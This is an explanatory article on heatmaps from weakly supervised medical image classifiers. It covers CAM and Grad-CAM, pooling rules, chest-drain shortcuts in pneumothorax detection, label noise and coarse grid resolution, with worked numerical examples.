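# Noisy and diffuse heatmaps from weakly supervised localisation in medical images, and what they mean for explaining models

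## What is a heatmap from a model trained only on image labels?

In medical imaging, a heatmap is a layer of colour over a scan. Warm colours mark the regions that, according to some calculation, contributed most to a model's prediction. The model is usually a classifier, which takes an image such as a chest radiograph and produces a score for each disease on a fixed list. Developers commonly train these classifiers on image-level labels, which record whether a finding is present in an image but not where. Locating a finding with such a model is called weakly supervised localisation, "weakly" because the training labels don't include locations.

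Many papers call the heatmap a saliency map. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe it as the most widely used method of explaining AI predictions in radiology. For example, a radiologist might see an orange patch over the part of a chest CT where the software detected a nodule. Computer-vision researchers developed most of the basic calculations behind these heatmaps between 2013 and 2016, using photographs of animals and everyday objects, and medical researchers later adopted them.

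### Many labels, few boxes

Hospitals produce image-level labels as a by-product of ordinary work. A radiologist reads a scan and writes a report naming the findings, and software can later extract those names from the text. A bounding box, the rectangle around a finding that serves as the reference for its location, requires a qualified person to examine the image separately and draw it.

For *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), 17 radiologists examined 18,000 chest radiographs from two Vietnamese hospitals and drew boxes around what they found. Three radiologists read each image independently, and two more experienced colleagues settled disagreements on the 3,000 test images. This required at least 54,000 readings for a collection that is small by the standards of the field. The paper also compares ten public collections of chest radiographs, including its own. All ten had image-level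 labels, but only three had marked locations, and one of those three contained just 247 images. The largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, had 377,110 images and no boxes.

One such collection is ChestX-ray8 (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which contains 108,948 frontal chest radiographs of 32,717 patients from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health. Its labels cover eight common findings, including pneumonia, nodules and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and come from the radiologists' reports rather than the images. Two text-mining programs searched the reports for disease names, and hand-written grammar rules then removed any disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. Without these rules, a phrase such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" would count as a report of all three.

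Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on 2,435 hand-annotated reports from another collection. Precision was 0.90 and recall 0.91, so about one in ten of the labels it assigned was wrong, and it missed about one in eleven of the correct ones. Recall for masses was only 0.40, but only 15 of the reports mentioned one. The finished collection had 24,636 images labelled with at least one of the eight findings and 84,312 treated as normal.

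The team picked 200 instances of each finding, and a board-certified radiologist drew a box around each one. This produced 1,600 boxes on 983 images, or 0.9% of the collection, which the team used only for testing. Paid crowd workers can mark objects in photographs but lack the training to mark disease, and Wang and colleagues thought that boxing every finding might be "completely nonviable for the time being". When they later enlarged the collection to 112,120 images and 14 findings, under the name ChestX-ray14, they kept the same boxes.

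Image-level labels have since become almost free. *More performant and scalable* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to label the reports of some 50,000 chest CT scans for 18 abnormalities, at a cost of about three dollars. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on the collection's official ones. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o labelled reports on arm radiographs and got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right. These labels still record only whether a finding is present or absent (or, in the GPT-4o study, uncertain), so there is at least as much reason as in 2017 to try to get locations from a classifier trained without them.

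### From scan to class score

A chest radiograph can measure 3000 by 2000 pixels, and Wang and colleagues first shrank each one to 1024 by 1024. They then passed the image through a convolutional network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Training determines what the filters respond to. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in the later layers tend to respond to larger and more specific structures.

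A feature map is the grid of responses from one filter. These grids usually get coarser from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues ended up with heatmaps of 32 by 32 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the shrunken radiograph. Their version of ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on photographs, had 2,048 feature maps at this stage of the network.

Pooling reduces each feature map to one number. Take a grid of only four cells, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and a feature map with the values (3, 0, 0, 1). Mean pooling turns it into 1 and maximum pooling into 3. Wang and colleagues also tried a compromise, log-sum-exp pooling:

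$$x_p = \frac{1}{r}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} e^{\,r\,x_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $r$ is a setting the developer chooses. As $r$ approaches zero, the result approaches the mean, and as $r$ grows, it approaches the maximum. For the four cells above, the result is 1.82 at $r = 1$ and 2.86 at $r = 10$.

For each disease, the classifier multiplies each pooled number by a weight specific to that disease, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is the class score, which another function converts into a probability. Training compares only this probability with the image-level label and adjusts the filters and weights to bring the two closer.

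### CAM and Grad-CAM

Pooling discards position, so a method that wants position back has to return to the feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed how little this takes when the pooling is a mean. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $w^c_k$ for the weight of that map for class $c$, and $b_c$ for the bias. The class score is then

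$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Swapping the order of the two sums changes nothing about the result, but it turns the score into an average over places:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum where later papers write a mean. The two differ by the constant factor $Z$, which has no effect on the picture.)

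Suppose the four-cell network has two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1 for pneumonia and a bias of zero:

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM: 2 × map 1 − map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is also the mean of the CAM, so the map accounts for the whole score. The top left cell raises the score for pneumonia, and the top right cell lowers it.

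The heatmap's average equals the score because the network uses mean pooling. With maximum pooling, the same two feature maps give a score of 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, but the heatmap is still (6, −2, 0, 2), which averages 1.5. Wang and colleagues got their best classification from log-sum-exp pooling at $r = 10$, which is close to a maximum, and a heatmap from such a network does not break down the score. Zhou and colleagues had another reason to prefer the mean. Every unresponsive cell lowers the mean, so training should favour filters that respond to the whole object, whereas a filter can produce a high maximum by responding to only one distinctive part. On photographs the advantage was modest, with a localisation error of 43.0% for the mean and 45.3% for the maximum.

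CAM needs a network in which the pooled feature maps feed directly into the final weighted sum. Other networks need rebuilding and retraining, which in most cases cost Zhou and colleagues one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement. Their method takes its weights from gradients, which measure how much the class score $y^c$ would change if the value in one cell of a feature map changed slightly. It averages these gradients over all cells of the map and then proceeds as CAM does:

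$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the four-cell network with mean pooling, raising any cell of the first map by one unit raises the score by 2/4, so the map's weight is 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.25. The weighted sum is (1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5), which is the CAM divided by four. Grad-CAM then sets the negative value to zero, which gives the heatmap (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Selvaraju and colleagues proved that the two methods' weights agree up to a constant factor in any network that CAM can handle. In other networks the gradient may vary from cell to cell, so a single average per feature map can misstate a particular cell's contribution.

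They dropped the negative values because these often belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the error in locating objects in photographs rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

### What reaches the screen

Software usually scales the heatmap to a fixed range, enlarges it to the size of the scan by interpolating between the cells, converts the values to colours and lays the result over the scan. If the grid has 32 by 32 cells and the radiograph has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each computed value covers 1,024 pixels. The interpolation creates the soft transitions between colours.

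A Grad-CAM overlay leaves out some information. In the example, the top right cell counted against pneumonia and the bottom left cell contributed nothing, but they look the same on the overlay. The overlay can also lose information about how strong the evidence was. If the software divides each map by its own highest value, feature maps a tenth as strong would produce exactly the same picture, although the class score would be 0.15 instead of 1.5. The brightest spot on such an overlay marks the highest value in that one image, and it can be just as bright when there is almost no evidence for the class.

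### Other ways to make a heatmap

An input-gradient map skips the feature maps and shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced it for convolutional networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made occlusion maps by moving a grey square across the image and recording the model's probability for the correct class at each position. An attention map comes from a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches. It shows how much weight the network gives to each patch when it gathers information for the final decision.

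Attention maps are appealing as explanations because they show weights from the model's own computation. One layer's weights give only a partial view because every layer mixes information from different patches. The usual remedy is attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, but Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe it as lacking a theoretical justification. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared attention maps with other methods on four kinds of medical image, including breast tumours and bone fractures, and concluded that their usefulness depended on the context.

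Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to transformers, which have no feature maps in the original sense. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a typical adaptation, which averages the gradients over the patches, computes one value per patch, arranges the values in a grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the radiograph. The developer has to choose where in the transformer to take the values from. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), Wall, Wang and colleagues list six candidate places within a single block of layers. Each gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning, so "Grad-CAM heatmaps" in two recent papers can show different quantities. They also examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers, and found that most did not fully describe their version.

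### Finding the disease and explaining the model

From the start, researchers have used the same maps for two purposes. Simonyan and colleagues presented theirs as a way to visualise a classifier and also entered them in an object localisation contest. Wang and colleagues wanted rough locations that could help with tasks such as drafting radiology reports automatically, and their maps located enlarged hearts far more reliably than small nodules. Reading-room software often presents its heatmap as an explanation of why the model gave its score.

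Each purpose has its own standard. Localisation is how well the heatmap matches the region that an expert marked. Faithfulness is how well it matches the evidence that the model used, whether or not that evidence makes medical sense. Poolpol and colleagues define faithfulness strictly, requiring an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM-style methods, also distinguishes localisation from faithfulness.

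The four-cell network shows why. If the radiologist's box covers the top left cell, the CAM peaks inside the box and its localisation is good. Now suppose the pneumonia is really at the bottom left. Localisation fails, but the model and the map are the same as before, and so is the map's faithfulness. Setting both feature maps to zero at the top left would lower the score from 1.5 to 0, and 1.5 is precisely the share that the map assigns to that cell (6 divided by 4). The map gives a correct account of a model that relies on the wrong place. (It is correct for the feature maps, at any rate. Which pixels of the scan lie behind a cell is a harder question.)

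Some real classifiers rely on the wrong parts of an image. Aktas and colleagues cite models for pneumothorax that responded to the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A faithful heatmap for one of these models would highlight the drain and score badly against a box around the pneumothorax. Conversely, according to Poolpol and colleagues, a heatmap may overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was prepared, without reflecting the evidence behind the prediction. Aktas and colleagues consider this more worrying, since nobody can tell such a heatmap from a faithful one by looking at it.

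Comparing heatmaps with boxes measures only localisation. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as covering parts of the image and checking whether the model's score falls when the heatmap's bright areas are covered. Selvaraju and colleagues made an early comparison of this sort on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This supports their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation. For years, such tests were almost unknown in radiology. Aktas and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some method of explanation, and only one formally measured how good the explanations were.

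## Why do image labels alone not settle where the disease is?

A classifier can label every radiograph correctly and still produce heatmaps that highlight the wrong place. Training compares only the predicted probability with the label, and many different heatmaps lead to the same probability.

### What the score leaves open

In the four-cell network, the map (6, 0, 0, 0) has all its evidence in the top left cell, (0, 0, 0, 6) has it all in the bottom right cell, and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) has it spread equally across the four cells. All three maps average 1.5, so with mean pooling they give the same class score of 1.5, the same probability and the same training error.

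Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, describe CAM in these terms. The network scores every patch of the image, but the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) depends on those scores only through their mean. With $Y$ for the image-level label, 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\Big(Y,\; b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)\Big)$$

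However, the network can't produce an arbitrary map for each image. It applies the same filters at every position of every radiograph, so a pattern that produces a high value in one image produces roughly the same value in others. If that pattern also appears in many images without the disease, the high values cause errors there, and training lowers them. Any correct location in the heatmap comes from such comparisons between images.

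### Mean, maximum and in between

A different pooling rule removes some of the ambiguity. Pinheiro and Collobert (2014), in *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks*, introduced log-sum-exp pooling to locate objects in photographs, and Wang and colleagues took it from them. For the peaked map (6, 0, 0, 0), it gives

$$\frac{1}{r}\log\frac{e^{6r}+3}{4}$$

and for the flat map it gives 1.5, whatever the value of $r$. The setting $r$ also controls which cells training adjusts. If the value in one cell rises slightly, the pooled value rises by that cell's share:

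$$\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial x_{ij}} = \frac{e^{r x_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{r x_{kl}}}$$

| Pooling rule | Score of (6, 0, 0, 0) | Score of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | Top left cell's share in the peaked map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 0.1 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | 4.62 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 10 | 5.86 | 1.5 | almost 100% |
| Maximum | 6 | 1.5 | 100% |

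(The table pools the class map itself, as Pinheiro and Collobert did. Wang and colleagues pooled the feature maps before weighting them. The order makes no difference with the mean, but it does with the other rules.)

With mean pooling, a positive label raises the scores of all cells equally, including those showing healthy tissue or the edge of the film, so the typical error is a map that spreads from the lesion into whatever usually surrounds it. Max pooling raises only the cell that already has the highest score, and its typical error is a single peak on one part of the lesion. Pinheiro and Collobert also found that max pooling trained poorly. Early in training, all the cells may have similar, wrong scores, and each step corrects only one of them. Log-sum-exp pooling treats cells with similar scores alike, and $r$ determines how close two scores must be to count as similar.

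Gudi, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2017), in *Object Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization*, showed both errors in a simple experiment. They placed handwritten digits at random positions on a blank background and trained networks to recognise the digit 3 from image-level labels. They then scored each network out of 100 on recognising the digit, on placing a point inside its bounding box, and on drawing a box that overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. (IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.)

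| Pooling rule | Recognising the digit | Point inside the box | Matching the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 99.8 | 98.9 | 69.5 |
| Mean | 99.4 | 82.3 | 79.1 |

The two networks perform almost identically as classifiers, but their maps differ greatly, which image-level labels would not have shown. Gudi and colleagues' compromise averages over windows of several sizes and takes the highest average for each size. It scored 95.8 on both location tests.

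It is less clear which rule works better on realistic images. Zhou and colleagues found that the mean worked slightly better on photographs, but on another collection of photographs, Gudi and colleagues scored 25.9 with the maximum and 15.6 with the mean at finding the box. The two experiments used different networks and different ways of turning a map into a box, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. On chest radiographs, Wang and colleagues found that the mean and the maximum classified about equally well, so they could not use classification results to choose between the two kinds of heatmap.

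None of these pooling rules depends on position. Moving the 6 from the top left cell to any other cell leaves the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp unchanged. Pooling affects how far a map spreads, but information about position still has to come from comparing images.

### A bag of patches with one label

Researchers call this kind of problem multiple-instance learning. The training data are bags of items, and each bag has a single label: positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative otherwise. In weakly supervised localisation, the bag is the image and the items are its patches. If $T_{ij}$ is 1 where the patch in row $i$ and column $j$ shows the disease and 0 elsewhere, then

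$$Y = \max_{i,j} T_{ij}$$

A correct negative label means that no patch shows the disease, but a positive label means only that at least one does. On a grid of four cells, there are 16 ways to mark the cells as diseased or healthy, and a positive label rules out only the one in which all four are healthy. On Wang and colleagues' grid of 32 by 32 cells, it leaves $2^{1024} - 1$ possibilities.

The learner therefore has to work largely by elimination. A pattern that often appears in negative images is unlikely to be the disease. The remaining candidates are patterns that appear in positive images and seldom in negative ones. These should include the disease, but they also include anything that tends to accompany it.

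### When the background predicts the label better

Choe and colleagues turned this into a precise condition. They suppose that every patch shows one of a fixed set of cues, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water. They then make a generous assumption: the learner knows exactly how well each cue predicts the image-level label. It gives each patch with cue $M$ the score

$$s(M) = p(Y = 1 \mid M)$$

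which is the probability that an image has the label, given that it contains this patch. To get a region from these scores, the learner marks every patch that scores at least some threshold $\tau$. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold that recovers the true region exists if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \geq 1$$

for every foreground cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ (a part of the object) and every background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$. In words, each part of the object must predict the label at least as well as anything in the background does.

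If every foreground cue scores higher than every background cue, a threshold between the two groups separates them. But if some background cue scores higher than part of the object, any threshold low enough to include that part also includes that cue. The lemma relies on a technical assumption that rules out awkward ties. In Choe and colleagues' example, water may predict the label "duck" better than a duck's feet do, in which case no threshold can mark the feet without also marking the water.

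The condition can fail for a part of the object if that part looks like something harmless or if labels are wrong, and both happen in radiology. If every label were right and every patch of the object unmistakable, any image with such a patch would have a positive label, so the top of the fraction would be 1 and the condition would always hold.

In pneumothorax, for example, the direct sign is often a faint line marking the edge of the collapsed lung, whereas a chest drain shows up clearly on the radiograph. In an invented set of 1,000 radiographs, 200 show a pneumothorax, and the faint edge is visible in all 200. In another 200, a skin fold or the border of a rib produces a patch that looks just like that edge. Drains appear in 150 of the images with a pneumothorax and in 50 of those without.

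| Cue | Images with pneumothorax | Images without | p(Y = 1 given the cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint edge of the lung | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Chest drain | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary lung | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |

The ratio of edge to drain is 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67, so the condition fails. A threshold of 0.6 marks only the drain, while a threshold of 0.4 marks both. No threshold marks the edge alone. In the 150 images that contain both, the heatmap's highest point lies on the drain, even though the classifier would correctly label those images positive.

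Real networks combine cues in more complicated ways, and a CAM only approximates the scores in the lemma. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained classifiers rely on the drain.

### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

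The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published result for this type of model, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that were correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The overall AUC mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated with a drain. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

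This comparison doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* by grouping cases by size. Their test set had 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs. Chest drains were present in 74.9% of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 12.7% of those without a pneumothorax. CheXNet, which was trained only on image-level labels, was strongly biased towards drains at every size of pneumothorax, so size can't be the whole explanation.

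In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax classifiers were more confident when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This held in two image collections and for both sexes.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately correlated drains with pneumothorax in their training data. In the training images, 75% of those with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where every pneumothorax had a drain and no other image did. Its AUC fell to 0.23 on test images where only those without a pneumothorax had drains. This is far worse than guessing, because the network usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to one with a pneumothorax and no drain.

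The network had nevertheless learned something about the disease itself. Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for images with and without drains, which gave an AUC of 0.73 on both test sets. This correction requires knowing which images contain a drain. It also changes only the final score, not the feature maps, so there is no reason to expect it to move a heatmap from the drain to the lung.

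### Findings that occur together

A second disease in the same image is harder to separate from the labelled one than a drain, which is a distinct object that a radiologist can point to and rule out. In ChestX-ray8, 703 of the 1,062 images labelled with pneumonia also had at least one of the other seven labels, as did 4,017 of the 6,331 images labelled with effusion (fluid around the lung). Wang and colleagues note that infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, often appears together with effusion and with atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung.

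If two findings, such as pneumonia and effusion, always occurred together, their labels would be identical across the collection. A classifier would have no basis for giving them different maps, and its map for pneumonia could just as well highlight the effusion. It needs images with only one of the findings to tell them apart. Pneumonia is the only one of the eight labels present in 359 of the 108,948 images.

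### Wrong labels

The argument so far has mostly assumed that the labels are correct, but when Wang and colleagues checked the text-mined labels, precision was only 0.74 for infiltration and 0.66 for pneumonia. They compared the labels with human annotations of the reports, so the check would miss any finding that the radiologist never wrote down.

The labels look worse when checked against the images. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and one other collection. The positive predictive values of the ChestX-ray14 labels were mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than those in the dataset's documentation. Qiu argues that a heatmap derived from such labels inherits their errors. This is plausible, but Qiu didn't test it by adding errors to the labels and measuring how much the heatmaps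 deteriorated.

The harm from a label error should depend on what else is in the image. Random errors weaken every cue, but errors that coincide with a visible object strengthen the wrong one. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Oakden-Rayner's finding that ChestX-ray14 has positive labels on images taken after treatment. In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 50 drained patients without a pneumothorax get a positive label because their reports still mention the treated one. The drain's score rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Suppose also that reports miss 20 of the pneumothoraces without a drain. The edge's score falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and the ratio of the edge's score to the drain's drops from 0.67 to 0.50.

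Such omissions are also more common for some diseases than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a set of bone and joint radiographs labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". In this set, 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, which is often subtle and rarely urgent. The team suspects that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A classifier trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as implants, and 0.76 for degenerative disease.

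### The most telling part of a lesion

Even with correct labels and no drain, a classifier may need only part of a lesion. Mean pooling should encourage it to respond to the rest as well, as Zhou and colleagues argued, but that incentive fades as the classifier becomes confident. With the usual logistic loss, a positive label pushes each cell upwards by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1 - p}{Z}$$

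where $p$ is the predicted probability. At a class score of 1.5, $p$ is 0.82 and $1 - p$ is 0.18. At a score of 5, $p$ is 0.993 and $1 - p$ is 0.007, so the push is about 27 times weaker. If the dense centre of a pneumonia is enough to bring the score to 5, training gains almost nothing from responding to its hazy margin as well.

The width of the heatmap may depend on which classes the classifier is trained to distinguish. A classifier might need only the beak to tell two similar birds apart, but could use the whole body to tell birds from mammals. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) tested this by relabelling 138,000 photographs of 500 animal species with broader and broader biological groups, retraining the classifier each time. Broader labels improved CAM's localisation score by up to 5.1 points, from 60.2.

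Boxes from the species-level maps were typically too large, and broader labels improved localisation by bringing them closer to the true size. This counts against the expectation that a classifier trained on fine distinctions always relies on too small a region. But at the broadest level, localisation got worse while classification kept improving. The maps broke into many pieces, and Cole and colleagues suspect that the classifier had begun to use general features of the scene, such as land or water. Training on image-level labels would not have penalised this. The results from these photographs don't establish whether an equivalent change, such as replacing "pneumothorax" with "abnormal", has the same effect on medical heatmaps.

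### What would remove the ambiguity

The lemma suggests adding two kinds of image. One is a negative image with the misleading background cue, such as a radiograph with a chest drain but no pneumothorax. The other is a positive image that shows the neglected part of the object without that cue, such as a radiograph of an untreated pneumothorax.

In the invented example, with all the labels correct, we could add 200 radiographs that have a drain but no pneumothorax, a quarter of which contain a skin fold or rib border that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. The drain's score would fall to 150 / 400, or 0.38, but the edge's score would fall only to 200 / 450, or 0.44. A threshold of 0.4 would then mark the edge and leave out the drain. Adding 124 such images would be enough to put the edge's score above the drain's. With untreated pneumothoraces instead, it would take more than 400 images,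 because they raise the edge's score without lowering the drain's.

The normal images in ChestX-ray8 can help a model distinguish a chest drain from the disease only if they show drains, and people with normal lungs seldom need one. Useful negative images include those of patients whose lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in place. Someone would have to check the labels on these images, because they are the most at risk of being wrongly labelled positive by text mining.

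Choosing such images requires knowing what the misleading cue is. Rueckel and colleagues point out that marking the disease itself avoids this requirement, because it directs training to the right region even when nobody has identified the cue. They compared two of their own models, an earlier one with outlines of the collapsed lung's edge for 47% of its pneumothorax images and a later one with outlines for all 3,993.

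| Model | AUC, pneumothorax without a tube | AUC, pneumothorax with a tube | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines for 47% of positive images | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.166 |
| Outlines for all positive images | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.061 |

The gap shrank by almost two thirds. The outlines may not be the only reason, since the later model also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test images.

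A model trained on outlines is no longer weakly supervised. Choe and colleagues conclude that some location labels are unavoidable anyway, because developers who claim to use none still choose thresholds and other settings by checking whether the maps highlight the right place. They propose setting aside a small, fixed number of images with marked locations for these choices. In their benchmark, however, a model trained directly on those few images did better than the weakly supervised methods.

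## Why do the heatmaps come out blurred or speckled?

Even when a classifier relies on the right patch of lung, its heatmap can be several centimetres too wide or break up into scattered dots. CAM and Grad-CAM compute their heatmaps on a coarse grid, which causes most of the blur, and in some networks Grad-CAM's averaging adds more. Speckle appears in methods that instead compute a value for every pixel.

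### The size of a cell

Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, one for every 32 pixels in each direction. If the radiograph shows a chest 35 cm wide, each cell covers 5 cm by 5 cm, or 25 cm². The box around a nodule 2 cm across covers 4 cm², so even a perfect heatmap, with only the correct cell lit, would mark about six times the area of the box.

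Larger input images help by making the heatmap's grid finer. On Wang and colleagues' 32 by 32 grid, each cell would be about 1.1 cm wide on the same chest, and the nodule's box would cover about three cells. Larger images also need more memory, so Wang and colleagues had to process fewer at a time. The boxes they computed from their heatmaps were still often larger than the radiologist's, which they attributed to the coarse grid.

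Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, turn this arithmetic into a rule. A target that fills a share $\rho$ of the image occupies about

$$n = \rho N$$

cells on a grid of $N$ cells. The 2 cm nodule occupies 0.16 cells on the 7 by 7 grid. After the usual enlargement, a heatmap's highest point always lies at the centre of a cell. A lesion narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no heatmap from that grid can peak inside it. The team therefore asks for about two cells in each direction, or four in all, which leaves some margin.

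They tested the rule on 859 brain MRI slices with outlined tumours. Their classifier distinguished between three types of tumour and tumour-free slices with 97.9% accuracy. The table gives Grad-CAM's hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the tumour.

| Tumour | Average share of the image | Cells on the 8 by 8 grid | Hit rate of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
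| Pituitary tumour | 1.41% | 0.90 | 1.3% |
| Glioma | 3.86% | 2.47 | 9.4% |
| Meningioma | 4.66% | 2.98 | 46.9% |

A point placed at random would locate pituitary tumours about as well as Grad-CAM. Yet the classifier recognised these tumours almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.99.

The number of cells limits how precise a heatmap can be, but doesn't predict how close it will come to that limit. Gliomas and meningiomas occupy similar numbers of cells, but their hit rates differ by a factor of five. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the classifier recognises gliomas partly by the swelling around them, which lies outside the tumour outline.

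### What enlargement adds

Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 4 and 0. To enlarge the map, the software fills the space between their centres with values such as 3, 2 and 1. On the 7 by 7 grid, this creates a smooth slope 5 cm long. The enlarged map has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent numbers. The network computed nothing at the points along the slope, but a radiologist could easily mistake the slope for evidence that fades towards the edge of a lesion.

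Interpolating in two directions can also leave crosses and diamond shapes in Grad-CAM overlays, as Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*.

### Each cell responds to a wide area

The overlay shows each cell's value over one small square, but pixels from a much larger area, called the cell's receptive field, can affect that value. The field grows with every layer because each filter combines several neighbouring values from the layer before. Araujo, Norris and Sim's software library *receptive field* gives a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel radiograph, so any pixel can affect any cell of the final grid.

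According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a pixel's influence follows a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the field, and only a fraction of the field matters in practice. Kim and colleagues measured this curve for VGG-16, an older network whose cells are 16 pixels wide, and found a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically, or roughly 5 cm on the 35 cm chest. With a curve this wide, only about 4% of the influence on a cell comes from the 16 by 16 square where the overlay shows its value.

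A bright cell is still a reasonable guide to the rough location of the evidence, although some of the evidence may come from the surrounding area. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014), researchers replaced small patches of a photograph with patches from other photographs that had the most similar features. The replacements matched the original well at the centres of the receptive fields, even though the fields extended over large parts of the image.

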